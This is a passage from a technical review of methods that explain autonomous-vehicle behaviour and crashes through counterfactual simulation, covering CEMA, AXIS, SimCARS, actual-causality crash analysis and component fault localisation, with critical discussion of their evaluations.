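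For the human comparison, 54 people in the United States watched short animations and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. The researchers chose 25 of the best explanations for each scenario and mixed them with five from CEMA. Another 200 people then rated samples of the mixed explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of these raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold and knew that the car had generated them.

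Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the human ones. They write that CEMA did significantly better when its explanations were not in bold, but their published regression coefficients imply the opposite. For people with no experience of automated driving, the coefficients give these average ratings:

| Presentation | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
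|---|---|---|
| CEMA's in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| None in bold | 3.09 | 3.10 |

CEMA's small lead therefore appeared only when people knew which explanations came from the car. Otherwise, they rated both kinds of explanation about equally, which is still a good result for sentences from a template.

Half the participants answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before reading the explanations, and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group. That group had read both human and CEMA explanations, so the effect of CEMA's explanations alone is unknown. People who rated CEMA highly also trusted self-driving cars more, but this may be because people who already trusted such cars liked the explanations more.

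User ratings show whether an explanation is clear and satisfying. The participants saw only an animation and could not check what the planner would have done without vehicle 1. They could have given a plausible but false explanation the same score.

### A language model that queries the simulator

Gyevnar and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 on the four scenarios. It explained the lane change and the merge after some prompting, but failed to explain the other two. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) then gave language models access to a simulator in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*. Their method, AXIS, lets the model remove a vehicle, add one, force a vehicle to carry out a manoeuvre from a chosen moment, or look up what a vehicle was doing. After each query, the model receives the result as text and writes a provisional explanation.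 After up to ten rounds, it writes a final answer.

To explain the lane change, a model might simulate the drive without vehicle 1, with the result that the ego vehicle stays in its lane. It might then restore vehicle 1 and force the ego vehicle to stay in its lane, which makes the drive slower and less safe. Forcing the action avoids the problem with CEMA's comparison of rewards. However, each answer comes from a single run, and AXIS does not measure a noise floor, so an apparent effect could be random variation.

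The tests used 22 questions about ten scenarios, each with up to five vehicles. Each language model answered once without the simulator and once with AXIS. A separate model, Claude 3.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for correctness by comparing them with the researchers' descriptions. It also used each explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action, choosing from four options for each prediction.

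| Language model | Correctness, alone → AXIS | Goal predicted, alone → AXIS | Next action predicted, alone → AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without an explanation, Claude 3.5 predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions. AXIS usually improved its goal predictions, but explanations from two of the models made its action predictions less accurate. There were 22 questions, so the rise from 59% to 73% for GPT-4.1 means three more correct answers.

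The comparison of correctness scores also favors AXIS. A model using AXIS writes an explanation in every round, about five on average, and the table uses the one that Claude 3.5 scored highest for correctness and user preference combined. The model without AXIS wrote only one explanation. If every attempt were equally likely to score 2, 3 or 4, one attempt would average 3.0 and the best of five independent attempts would average about 3.9, even if the simulator did not improve the explanations.

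The results for individual scenarios allow a fairer comparison because they average over all rounds. In the seven scenarios without hidden vehicles, AXIS raised correctness by a question-weighted average of about 0.6 points for GPT-4.1, 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.3 for o4-mini. The gain was less than 0.1 for Llama and DeepSeek-R1. The simulator probably did help some of the models, and these averages may understate what AXIS can do because they include early explanations based on only one or two queries.

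One of the reference descriptions was wrong. In the 2025 version, a vehicle moves to the right to prepare for a right turn, but the description given to Claude 3.5 has it moving to the left. A correct explanation could therefore have received a lower score for contradicting the reference description.

A year later, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) published a version under the same title, reporting that AXIS worked well when everyone drove sensibly but had trouble with erratic drivers and hidden vehicles. The language models assumed that drivers follow the rules, so they never tried forcing a driver to behave irrationally. The researchers also suggest that DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest correctness with AXIS because it used removals and forced manoeuvres less. But DeepSeek-V3 also scored lowest without the simulator, and AXIS improved its score more than those of three of the other four models.

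### When a method can look up the answers

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez scored attention by removing each vehicle in the simulator and checking whether the plan changed. If researchers scored AXIS the same way, it could run the same test before answering, whereas attention weights are used to identify the causes without this test. In a scene with four other vehicles, AXIS could test them all in four rounds, copy the results into its explanation, and get perfect precision and recall.

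Comparing methods this way is circular, but looking up the answer in the simulator is sensible if engineers will have the simulator whenever they need an explanation. Even then, the score would provide little evidence of how well the method chooses its queries or answers questions it has not tested. It would also not reflect the simulator's own errors.

CEMA and AXIS partly avoid this problem because their main reference answers come from people. But human descriptions are less reliable evidence of what a planner responds to than rerunning the planner with a vehicle removed. AXIS's comparison with the language model alone is also uneven, because that model cannot query the simulator. AXIS's gain could come from how it chooses queries or from having any simulation results.

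Equal simulation budgets would help separate these. A simple program could remove the other vehicles one at a time and give the results to the language model. No AXIS scenario has more than four other vehicles, so this would take fewer runs than the five or so rounds AXIS uses on average. If the model then explained the scene just as well, letting it choose the queries would have little benefit.

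A second simulator would test whether an explanation depends on the details of the first. This should be practical for IGP2, because it ran in CARLA in XAVI's tests, while CEMA and AXIS used simpler simulators. Researchers could produce an explanation in one simulator and check its predictions in the other, using the same planner. If the results disagreed, someone would still have to find out which simulator was wrong, and matching results could reflect a mistake that both simulators share.

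Researchers can also test a method on interventions it was not allowed to simulate. For example, they might let it remove vehicles, then ask what the ego vehicle would do if vehicle 1 braked half as hard or cut in two seconds later. The method could not copy the answer from its removal results. AXIS's prediction tests do not use withheld interventions, because they cover the vehicle's goal and next action in the original scenario.

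The evaluations of CEMA and AXIS used none of these three remedies. In research on language models, the AI company Anthropic has done something close to withholding interventions. Its system ran thousands of investigations into why a model behaved as it did, and measured what happened when the prompt changed. Other models, acting as judges, then predicted from a transcript whether a particular change would alter the behaviour. The measured outcomes, rather than the written explanations, served as the correct answers. Some of the judges also had tools for reading the model's internal activity, but none did better than a judge with only the transcript. If every judge had been able to run the changed prompt, they could all have got the answer that way, and the test would not have shown whether the tools helped.

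## Finding which driver influenced which in recorded traffic

Suppose a film of a motorway shows one car braking and the car behind it braking a second later. The second driver may have reacted to the first, or both may have seen the same queue ahead. To find out which, we need to know whether the second driver would have braked if the first had not. Researchers can simulate that alternative, starting from the recorded positions and speeds.

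### Looking for influence in speed records

Some methods look for influence in the recorded speeds alone, without simulating anything. A classic example is Granger causality, which compares two ways of predicting the follower's speed:

follower's speed = weighted sum of its own past speeds + error

follower's speed = weighted sum of its own past speeds + weighted sum of the leader's past speeds + error

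If the second equation predicts significantly better, the method draws a causal link from leader to follower. But one car's motion can help predict another's without influencing it. For example, two cars that slow down one after the other for the same speed-limit sign may pass the test even if neither driver noticed the other.

Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*, tested ten methods of this general kind. Each scene had a leader, a follower and a third vehicle that should have had no influence on either. They scored the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are:

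F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Some methods scored close to a perfect 1.0 on synthetic scenes, but the best score on real recordings was about 0.565. The synthetic scenes lasted 50 to 70 seconds and contained twelve interactions, and the follower always reacted after half a second. The real scenes typically lasted 30 seconds or less and had a few interactions at most, with reaction times that varied. Such short recordings contain too few examples for a method that needs many repetitions of the same pattern.

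### SimCARS v1

In *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, Howard and Kunze (2023) used simulation instead of repetition. Their method, later named SimCARS v1, first divides each track into decisions. A decision begins when a vehicle's acceleration or braking passes 0.2 m/s², and it counts if it lasts at least a second and changes the speed by at least 1 m/s.

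For each pair of decisions by different drivers, the method simulates four versions of the scene: with both decisions, with only the earlier one, with only the later one, and with neither. When a leader brakes and a close follower brakes in response, the results might look like this:

| Leader brakes | Follower brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No collision |
| Yes | No | Follower hits leader |
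| No | Yes | No collision |
| No | No | No collision |

The simplest variant, which Howard and Kunze call agency-based, considers only collisions between the two vehicles. There is a link if the vehicles do not collide when both decisions are kept or both are removed, but do collide in at least one of the two cases where only one decision is removed. In the table, the leader's braking forced the follower to brake. The rule also covers a leader who speeds up, making it safe for the follower to do the same.

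A second variant gives each moment a reward for the later driver, which is zero after a collision and otherwise:

reward = (1 − e^(−time to collision)) × (1 − 0.5 × e^(−0.1 × speed))

Time is in seconds and speed in m/s. The method takes the lowest reward, R, in each of the four simulations and calculates:

score = (R with both − R with only the earlier decision) + (R with neither − R with only the later decision)

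The first bracket measures how much the reaction helped, and the second measures how much the same action would have hurt if there had been nothing to react to. A score at or above a chosen threshold counts as a link. The hybrid variant accepts links from either test, but rejects some cases in which neither decision would have led to a collision.

Howard and Kunze tested all three variants on 3,396 scenes from highD, a dataset of German motorway recordings. The agency-based variant had the best average F1, 0.649, followed by the hybrid at 0.643 and the reward-based variant at 0.514. DYNOTEARS, the best time-series method, scored about 0.2 below the top two. The reward test made the hybrid worse, since the hybrid did best with its threshold at the maximum, where that test added the fewest links.

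Howard's doctoral thesis, *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions* (2025), identifies a more basic flaw. v1 switches the follower's reaction on and off directly, which cuts the causal path it is supposed to test. It shows whether the follower's braking was useful after the leader braked, but not whether the follower would have braked anyway. A driver who was already slowing for an exit could produce exactly the results in the table.

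The alternative can be unrealistic, as an example in the thesis shows. A leader brakes to avoid the vehicle in front, and the follower brakes too. If the leader doesn't brake, it crashes into that vehicle while the follower carries on unharmed, so the method finds a link. A real driver would almost certainly brake on seeing a crash directly ahead.

### What the driver values

SimCARS v2, from the 2025 paper by Howard and colleagues, predicts the driver's decision instead of switching it on and off. It uses the modular causal model described earlier as its simulator. It first simulates other actions that the second driver could have taken at that moment and uses them to estimate what that driver valued. Then, as in the example of the red and green cars, it plans for the second driver with and without the first driver's action and compares the two plans.

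This estimate is a form of abduction. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms plus a constant, and the weights are the driver's reward profile.

| Term | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | 1 ÷ (1 + e^(lanes moved)) | The vehicle moves across in one direction, not the other |
| Distance | Gap ÷ (2 s × final speed), at most 1 | The gap is at least two seconds |
| Faster | e^(0.05 × (final speed − 31.3 m/s)) | The vehicle ends up fast |
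| Slower | e^(−0.05 × final speed) | The vehicle ends up slow |
| No collision | 1 if outside forces stay below 1,000 N, otherwise 0 | Nothing hits the vehicle |

To find the weights, the method gives each simulated action a target reward that depends on how closely its outcome resembles the real one:

target = e^(−distance between simulated and real outcome)

An outcome identical to the recorded one gets a target of 1, and less similar outcomes get lower targets. Linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce these targets. In effect, the method assumes that the driver got roughly what they wanted and looks for preferences that would make that outcome the best choice.

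The distance formula gives much more importance to lanes than to moderate changes of speed. Ending up one lane away from the real outcome alone reduces the target to 0.37, while a final speed of 24 m/s instead of 30 m/s reduces it only to 0.98. The lane weight may therefore be easier to estimate than the speed weights, although two cars in the same lane mostly react to each other by changing speed.

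All the weights come from one decision, so they cannot be checked against another. A distracted driver who gets too close to the car in front looks the same as one who does not mind being close. If the driver cared about something missing from the table, such as reaching an exit, the regression may attribute the choice to one of the listed terms. Howard and colleagues suggest that such errors make the method overlook some real influences.

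### Comparing two plans for a merging car

Each plan consists of a target speed and a target lane, with a time for reaching each. The difference between two plans is:

difference = 0.1 × √(S² + T² + L + U²)

S is the difference between the target speeds, divided by their average, and T is the difference, in seconds, between the times for reaching them. L is 10 if the target lanes differ and 0 if they don't, and U is the difference between the times for reaching the lane.

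In one recorded scene, a car joins a motorway from a slip road just after a driver already on the motorway has sped up. The merging driver's reward profile suggests that they want to change lanes without a collision. Their plan in the observed world is to merge, but if the other driver had not sped up, it would be to slow down first, because merging immediately would risk a crash. The method therefore identifies the other driver's acceleration as an influence on the merge.

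Suppose the target speeds were 25 m/s in the first plan and 20 m/s in the second, with the same lane and timing. S would be 5 ÷ 22.5, or 0.22, and the difference between the plans would be 0.022. The method performed best with a threshold of zero, which counts any difference as influence. This threshold is workable because the planner chooses from a set of candidate actions and can pick exactly the same one twice.

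This merge would not count at 0.1, the next threshold Howard and colleagues tried. If only the target speeds differ, one has to be more than three times the other to exceed 0.1. This probably helps explain why higher thresholds missed more links.

SimCARS tests only earlier actions as possible causes of later ones. If the driver on the motorway sped up because a car was visibly about to merge, the merging driver also influenced the motorway driver. SimCARS could detect that influence only if the merging driver had already taken an action it recognised.

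### Results on 115 motorway scenes

Howard and colleagues tested v2 on 115 highD scenes, each with a leader, a close follower and one or more vehicles in other lanes. Its best F1 was 0.768, with a recall of 0.835. Only the agency-based variant of v1 had a higher F1. The thesis gives somewhat different figures for the same scenes, in which the hybrid is also ahead of v2.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
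|---|---|---|---|
| SimCARS v1, agency-based | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.837 |
| SimCARS v1, hybrid | 0.790 | 0.896 | 0.773 |
| SimCARS v2 | 0.827 | 0.835 | 0.749 |
| SimCARS v1, reward-based | 0.333 | 0.904 | 0.420 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.118 | 0.800 | 0.197 |
| Random guessing | 0.060 | 0.800 | 0.110 |

Each scene has exactly one correct link, so recall is the share of scenes in which a method found it. The agency-based variant found it in 103 of the 115 scenes, and v2 found it in 96. A gap of seven scenes is not much evidence that one is better at finding links, especially since the table uses the thresholds that worked best on these same scenes. The improvement over the reward-based variant is much larger and comes almost entirely from fewer false links.

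The newer method also has advantages that F1 does not measure. Its reward profile gives a reason for each link. It can also detect gentle changes of speed, which the agency-based variant misses if removing them does not lead to a collision. Howard shows two such scenes, in which v2 found the correct link and the agency-based variant found none.

### A plausible link from an absurd plan

Finding the right link is not enough, as a scene at a road junction shows. SimCARS v2 reported that one vehicle had influenced another, which Howard and colleagues think was probably true. But it reported the link because the two plans it compared differed, and in both plans a vehicle veered off the road.

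The simulator had no rule for what a vehicle should do where a lane branches, and the reward had no term for staying on the road. Adding both would fix this particular fault, but it would not have shown up in the score, because the benchmark checks only which vehicles the method links. An engineer who asked why the second driver reacted would have received an explanation based on a manoeuvre no driver would consider.

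A motorway scene has a milder version of the problem. One car overtakes another after a third changes lane. When that lane change is removed, the planner chooses an indirect route across the lanes. Howard attributes this partly to the lack of a term for the rules about which side to overtake on.

### Links assumed from the layout of traffic

The reference answers for the 115 scenes do not come from observing what would have happened otherwise. Howard selected the scenes automatically, using these rules:

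- The leader and follower are in the same lane, with nobody between them.
- The follower gets within 10 m of the leader, while the leader has more than 20 m of space ahead.
- Both change speed by more than 20% of their maximum.
- Every other vehicle is in a different lane, with no two of them sharing one.
- Nobody changes lanes, and the scene lasts at least ten seconds.

The leader and follower then count as causally linked, and all other pairs count as unlinked. The reasoning is that a follower this close would hit the leader if the leader braked and the follower did not respond, and could not safely speed up unless the leader did. This is reasonable for most pairs, but the agency-based variant applies almost the same test, which may partly explain its high score.

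Under these rules, a program could score a perfect 1.0 without simulating anything, by linking any two vehicles in the same lane. The time-series methods could not use this shortcut because they received only speeds or accelerations, whereas SimCARS also had positions and lanes. Its large lead over them therefore reflects this extra information as well as its simulation of alternatives.

The test does not show who influenced whom either. Howard could not determine the direction automatically, since a tailgating follower can also make a leader speed up, so the test counts a link in either direction as correct. It counts a real influence from another lane as an error. For example, if a car pulls alongside and prevents the follower from overtaking, a method that detects this influence gets a lower precision score.

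The assumed link may sometimes be wrong. Howard considers highD free of the hidden common causes that traffic lights create in city recordings, but drivers on a motorway can also slow for the same sign or a queue they can both see. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) examined when vehicles in six datasets began to change speed. In about half of the 1,324 following events in highD, both vehicles began to change speed within 0.4 seconds of each other, too close together to establish an order. In another 7%, only one vehicle changed speed measurably. These figures show that the simple pattern of a leader acting and a follower responding is far from universal. They are not an error rate for Howard's labels, because the scenes were chosen differently and a driver who anticipates the leader may react almost at once.

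Position is even weaker evidence of influence where drivers do not keep to lanes. *Leader-Follower Identification Methodology for Non-Lane Disciplined Heterogeneous Traffic Using Steady State Features* (2025) describes a vehicle in recordings from Chennai that appeared to be following another but was moving sideways to look for a chance to overtake. Newer datasets still use similar rules. *CausalDrive* (2026) can record a cut-in as having forced the car behind to brake if that car then decelerates at more than 1.5 m/s².

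### Human labels and simulator re-runs

People can label the recordings instead. For *CausalAgents* (2022), labellers marked every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in the self-driving car's position. They were told that causality is "an inherently subjective label" and that they should include doubtful cases, which favours recall over precision.

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, argue that human labels miss indirect influence. In their example, an elderly pedestrian makes another pedestrian change course, who then gets in the way of the person whose movement is being explained. They used a crowd simulator to remove one pedestrian at a time and measured how far that person's path shifted. They found that removing more than two pedestrians together often changed the path even when removing each one alone had no effect. Someone labelling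 road users one by one would miss this joint influence.

Zhang and colleagues reran one world with a single event left out for their video benchmark, and researchers could do the same for traffic in CARLA. They could program some followers to react to the leader and others to react only to a red light further ahead, then give SimCARS the recorded tracks. Matched runs without the leader's braking would show whether each follower still slowed down, and by how much. These runs would establish the direction of influence, including for pairs where the layout suggests the wrong answer.

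Howard had synthetic scenes with a programmed follower but did not test SimCARS on them because they lacked vehicle outlines and sideways movement. Good results in CARLA would show that the method can recover influence between simulated drivers, whose motives might be simpler than those of real drivers. An experiment with real drivers on a test track could have the leader brake at randomly chosen moments. It would measure how often this makes a follower brake, but only on average.

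## Explaining crashes by removing parts of the scene

Removing one object at a time, as the attention study did, misses causes that would each have been enough alone, like the two vehicles that each blocked the lane. The same can happen with a crash. Suppose a car swerves to avoid two boxes lying side by side in its lane and hits a barrier. If either box alone would have made it swerve, only removing both boxes prevents the crash.

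Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality covers such cases by allowing a cause to have several parts. In the simplified version that researchers apply to driving, a group of objects is a cause of a crash if removing the whole group changes the outcome but removing only some of the group does not. The two boxes together are then a cause, and each box is part of it.

### What counts as the same crash

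*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to crashes in LiteRacer, a simple simulator in which a neural network steers a car along a track with obstacles. In its causal model, the variables are whether each obstacle is present, and the outcome is whether the car crashes in the same way as in the original run. The method treats the network as a black box, so finding the outcome for a given set of obstacles requires running the simulator.

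Crashing "in the same way" means hitting the same obstacle. Suppose one obstacle stands directly behind another, and the car hits the first. If the first were removed, the car would hit the second. If the model recorded only whether the car crashed, the first obstacle would therefore seem irrelevant. The model also excludes obstacles that the car's lidar never detected, such as those far beyond the crash, because they cannot have affected the steering.

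Under this strict definition, the model counts the original crash as avoided even if the car hits a different obstacle instead, which is a drawback for anyone trying to make the car safer.

### Sufficient and necessary explanations

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* uses this model to define two kinds of explanation. A sufficient explanation is a minimal group of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal group whose removal from the full scene changes the outcome. A group is minimal if no smaller part of it meets the same condition.

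In the paper's example, the car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does. Obstacles 1 and 3 are therefore a necessary explanation, although they could not reproduce the crash alone. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent this crash, but an engineer would learn nothing new from that. Removing obstacle 5 might prevent it too, since obstacle 5 belongs to both sufficient groups, but confirming this would take another run.

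Sufficient explanations help engineers reproduce a failure. An engineer can debug the car with three obstacles instead of a whole track, or keep those three and vary everything else to create new tests. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) also turn one failure into many tests. They have a language model suggest different weather, routes or road users while keeping the conflict that led to the collision, then run the new scenarios and check whether the original cause is still present.

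That last check matters because a sufficient group may stop being sufficient when other objects are present. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash that can be reproduced with only obstacles 7, 8 and 9 present. Removing obstacle 0 from the full scene prevents the crash, even though 7, 8 and 9 remain. Presumably, the other obstacles cause the car to take a path that avoids the crash.

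Necessary explanations help prevent failures because they identify what would have to change in the scene. An engineer usually can't remove obstacles from the road, but a group like obstacles 1 and 3 shows which ones the software has to handle better. Fixing its response to only one of them may not be enough.

### Degree of responsibility

Trying every combination of obstacles quickly becomes impractical. Fifteen obstacles have 32,768 possible subsets, and each needs a simulator run. The search therefore starts with the obstacles that seem most important, using a measure called the degree of responsibility:

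responsibility = 1 ÷ number of obstacles in the smallest necessary explanation that includes this one

An obstacle that belongs to no necessary explanation has a responsibility of zero. In the example, obstacle 6 has a responsibility of 1, and obstacles 1 and 3 have one half each. The two boxes in the road would also get one half each, whereas removing them one at a time would give both a score of zero.

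Calculating responsibility exactly would require the same exhaustive search, so the method estimates it:

1. It runs the original crash and notes which obstacles the car detected.
2. It removes random groups of these obstacles, in 50 runs.
3. It keeps the groups whose removal changed the outcome, and discards any that contain a smaller such group.
4. It gives each obstacle a responsibility based on the smallest remaining group that includes it.
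5. It removes the obstacles in order of responsibility, adding one more each time, until the outcome changes.
6. It tries smaller parts of the removed group, to find out which obstacles it can put back.

A poor estimate slows the search but does not make its answer wrong, because the method checks the final answer in the simulator. The method requires only that the car would not crash on an empty track.

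### Runs needed in LiteRacer and MetaDrive

The tests covered twelve tracks in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more realistic driving simulator, with 100 crashes per track. None used CARLA. The researchers did not allow the search to remove the obstacle the car had hit, which ruled out the obvious answer. They compared the method with an exhaustive search that tries removing single obstacles first, then pairs, and so on. The table shows the number of runs for some tracks.

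| Track | 15 obstacles, exhaustive → guided | 19 obstacles, exhaustive → guided |
|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, sinusoidal, short and narrow | 442 → 161 | 2,816 → 2,076 |
| LiteRacer, lane shift, long and wide | 161 → 52 | 402 → 161 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 437 → 343 | 340 → 324 |
| MetaDrive, straight | 761 → 573 | 972 → 836 |
| MetaDrive, mixed | 284 → 255 | 799 → 713 |

The guided search needed fewer runs on every track, but in MetaDrive the difference was often small. It may be even smaller, because the figures do not seem to include all 50 sampling runs. On the lane-shift track, the exhaustive search took 161 runs, more than the 105 needed to try every single obstacle and every pair, so some crashes must have required removing at least three obstacles. If the guided search's figure included all its sampling, it would have solved these crashes within two runs of finishing that sampling, which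 is very unlikely. Adding 50 runs would bring the guided search to 305 on MetaDrive's mixed track with 15 obstacles, compared with 284 for the exhaustive search. The paper notes that in some MetaDrive settings the guidance did not fully make up for the extra sampling runs.

Elimelech and colleagues searched for sufficient explanations of 32 LiteRacer crashes and reported the number of sampling runs separately. With 15 obstacles, the exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 runs. The guided search took 399, including 200 for sampling, and still found the smallest explanations, which had a median of three obstacles. With six obstacles, there were only 64 combinations to try, so sampling wasn't worth doing. Reducing the sampling from 200 runs to 100 increased the total for the 15-obstacle search to 1,261 runs.

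These simulators are fast enough for such searches, as 400 runs took about 7 to 27 minutes. Foster and colleagues reported 13 minutes per run for full CARLA routes, and at that rate 343 runs would take about three days. The model also depends on the same obstacles always giving the same result, and the obstacles never move. In busy traffic, a researcher would have to repeat many of the runs to distinguish the effect of a removal from random variation between runs.

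### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and several obstacles can end up with the same responsibility. In the crash that obstacles 7, 8 and 9 can reproduce, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash, so all five have a responsibility of 1. Yaacov and colleagues separate them by moving obstacles and measuring how large a change it takes to avoid the crash:

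responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + size of the smallest change that works and includes this obstacle)

The new scores are 0.90 for obstacle 8, 0.66 for 9, 0.55 for 7, 0.38 for 5 and 0.36 for 0. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a change of about 0.11 in the units of the distance measure, and a score of 0.36 to a change of about 1.8. A small shift involving obstacle 8 was enough to avoid the crash, which suggests the car barely hit something. When searches for sufficient explanations used this ranking, they consistently needed fewer runs than searches based on removal alone.

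### Comparison with DeCaF and random search

Once the method has found which obstacles matter, it moves them at random. Of the resulting scenes in which the car avoids the crash, it returns the one closest to the original.

The paper compared this with random changes to the whole scene and with DeCaF, a method from *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026). DeCaF learns from earlier tests which inputs pass and which fail, then looks for a passing input close to the failing one. It also summarises what the passing inputs have in common. For example, if a cruise control must stay 50 m behind the car in front, DeCaF might report that the test passes if that car brakes at no more than 0.5 m/s² for the first five seconds.

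In LiteRacer, the new method and random search avoided the original crash every time, but DeCaF occasionally failed. MetaDrive was harder. Each table cell gives the results for necessary explanations, DeCaF and random search, in that order. The success rates are averages over 15 to 19 obstacles with 100 runs per crash, and the other columns are for 19 obstacles with 400 runs.

| MetaDrive track | Original crash avoided | Distance from original scene | Minutes |
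|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 87% / 59% / 74% | 0.19 / 0.21 / 0.36 | 15 / 21 / 13 |
| Straight | 74% / 27% / 38% | 0.21 / 0.39 / 0.42 | 7 / 8 / 7 |
| Mixed | 80% / 54% / 60% | 0.13 / 0.22 / 0.29 | 12 / 15 / 10 |

Across both simulators, necessary explanations led to the closest scenes in 74 of 75 combinations of track and obstacle count. The distances cover only crashes that all three methods avoided, so skipping difficult crashes gave DeCaF no advantage.

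Equal budgets are a fair test of what an engineer gets for a given amount of computing, but they probably don't show DeCaF at its best. Ghazal and colleagues designed it for input signals such as throttle and brake, and its best version repaired 82% of failures on average in their tests. Each training example in those tests came from a search of up to 300 steps, whereas in the comparison DeCaF had at most 400 runs in total.

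### Replacing one component at a time

An explanation in terms of obstacles does not identify the fault in the software, because a failure in any component can end in the same crash. Driving systems such as Baidu's Apollo consist of separate components, often built by different teams. Perception detects objects, prediction estimates where they will go, localisation works out where the car is, the planner chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking.

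In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) replace a suspected component with an ideal substitute. Switching it off wouldn't work, because the next component needs its output. The simulator has every object's current position and future path, so it can supply perfect perception, prediction and localisation. For perfect control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path. There is no ideal planner, so the tool first replaces everything else. If the car still breaks a rule, the tool attributes the violation to the planner. If not, the tool restores the original components and replaces them one at a time until the violation disappears.

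The tool then searches for the latest moment at which correct output from that component would still have prevented the violation. It starts by substituting correct output from halfway through the drive onwards. If that prevents the violation, it tries a later starting point, and otherwise an earlier one. Searching 1,000 messages takes about ten reruns. For the planner, the tool reports the first planned path that breaks a rule.

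Wan and colleagues tested the tool with Apollo 7.0 and LGSVL, another driving simulator. It identified the right component for all eight real bugs, but seven of these were in the planner, so always answering "the planner" would have been nearly as accurate. The researchers also inserted faults into all five components, which was a better test, and the tool again named the right component every time. It took about three minutes for planner faults and 15 to 20 for most others, whereas an experienced researcher might need half a day or more to understand one drive.

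In one case, two obstacles beside the lane made the car stop permanently. The tool traced the failure to the planner, and the researchers then compared the code that ran in the failed planning step with the code that ran in a successful one. This narrowed the search from 400,000 lines of code to 53, which included the faulty check of whether the car had room to pass.

Reruns of the same scene did not match exactly, so the tool pairs messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration instead of by time. For one control fault, it still picked a message less than a second away from the correct one.

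A more basic problem is that the tool compares each component with a perfect version of it. Suppose the planner brakes too late whenever the measured position of a pedestrian is off by 20 cm, an error that any real sensor might make. With perfect perception the car stops in time, so the tool attributes the crash to perception, even though making the planner more cautious may be the better fix.

The tool also assumes that only one component is at fault. Wan and colleagues argue that two independent faults would rarely coincide, since Waymo's cars can drive up to 18,000 miles between disengagements. But one difficult object can expose several faults at once, so the faults may not be independent.

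### Several faults in sensor fusion

A traffic cone is such an object. It reflects few lidar points, so both lidar methods in Autoware's perception software have trouble detecting it. One is a neural network and the other groups neighbouring points into objects. A third method uses the camera, and the software merges the results of all three. If all three miss the cone, replacing one faulty module may have no effect, just as removing one of the two boxes had none.

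*Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause of a perception failure by following the structure of the software. Where branches meet, the method replaces the output of the shortest branch with the correct objects. If the merged result becomes correct, the method keeps that branch and ignores the others. If the result stays wrong, the merging step is at fault, and the method continues with the other branches.

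The method then splits the remaining chain of modules in half and corrects the output of the first half. If the failure persists, the second half contains a fault. The method checks the first half separately, using that half's own output instead of the final result, so that a later fault cannot hide an earlier one. It repeats these steps until it has classified every module.

The result is a group of modules that must be repaired together, much like a necessary explanation for a crash. For the traffic cone, there are three such groups, one for each branch. In the neural-network branch, for example, the detector sometimes misses the cone, and when it does find it, a later validation module may discard it.

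Wang and colleagues tested the method in CARLA 0.9.14 with seven groups of real Autoware faults, six of which involved more than one module. They also inserted faults themselves and compared the results with those of Wan and colleagues' approach.

| Faults | F1, Wang → Wan | Recall, Wang → Wan | Minutes, Wang → Wan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 95.4% → 67.2% | 95.1% → 56.0% | 4.7 → 3.6 |
| One inserted | 96.7% → 91.2% | 97.5% → 91.2% | 1.6 → 1.6 |
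| Several inserted | 88.6% → 57.3% | 89.8% → 43.0% | 3.9 → 2.7 |

The older approach had low recall because it usually found one genuine fault and then stopped. When there was only one fault, the two approaches' results were much closer.

The F1 scores compare each answer with the correct group it matches best, which is reasonable for a developer who needs one working repair. A score based on all the groups together is more relevant to a developer who wants to know about every fault. On the pipeline with three branches, scoring this way lowers the result from 97.5% to 78.3%.

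The method also worked on Apollo, where correcting the camera detector alone did not make a missed pedestrian appear, because the fusion module ignored the detection. Wang and colleagues used the method on a real test car to diagnose a missed pedestrian and a missed traffic cone. These were perception failures, so the researchers could check a repair by looking at the corrected perception output, without determining how the car would have driven.

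They did not cover faults that cause a failure only in combination. Repairing either fault would prevent such a failure, so a method that stops at the first successful repair could leave the other in place. Wang and colleagues found no such case among the Autoware faults.

### Diagnosis without rerunning the scene

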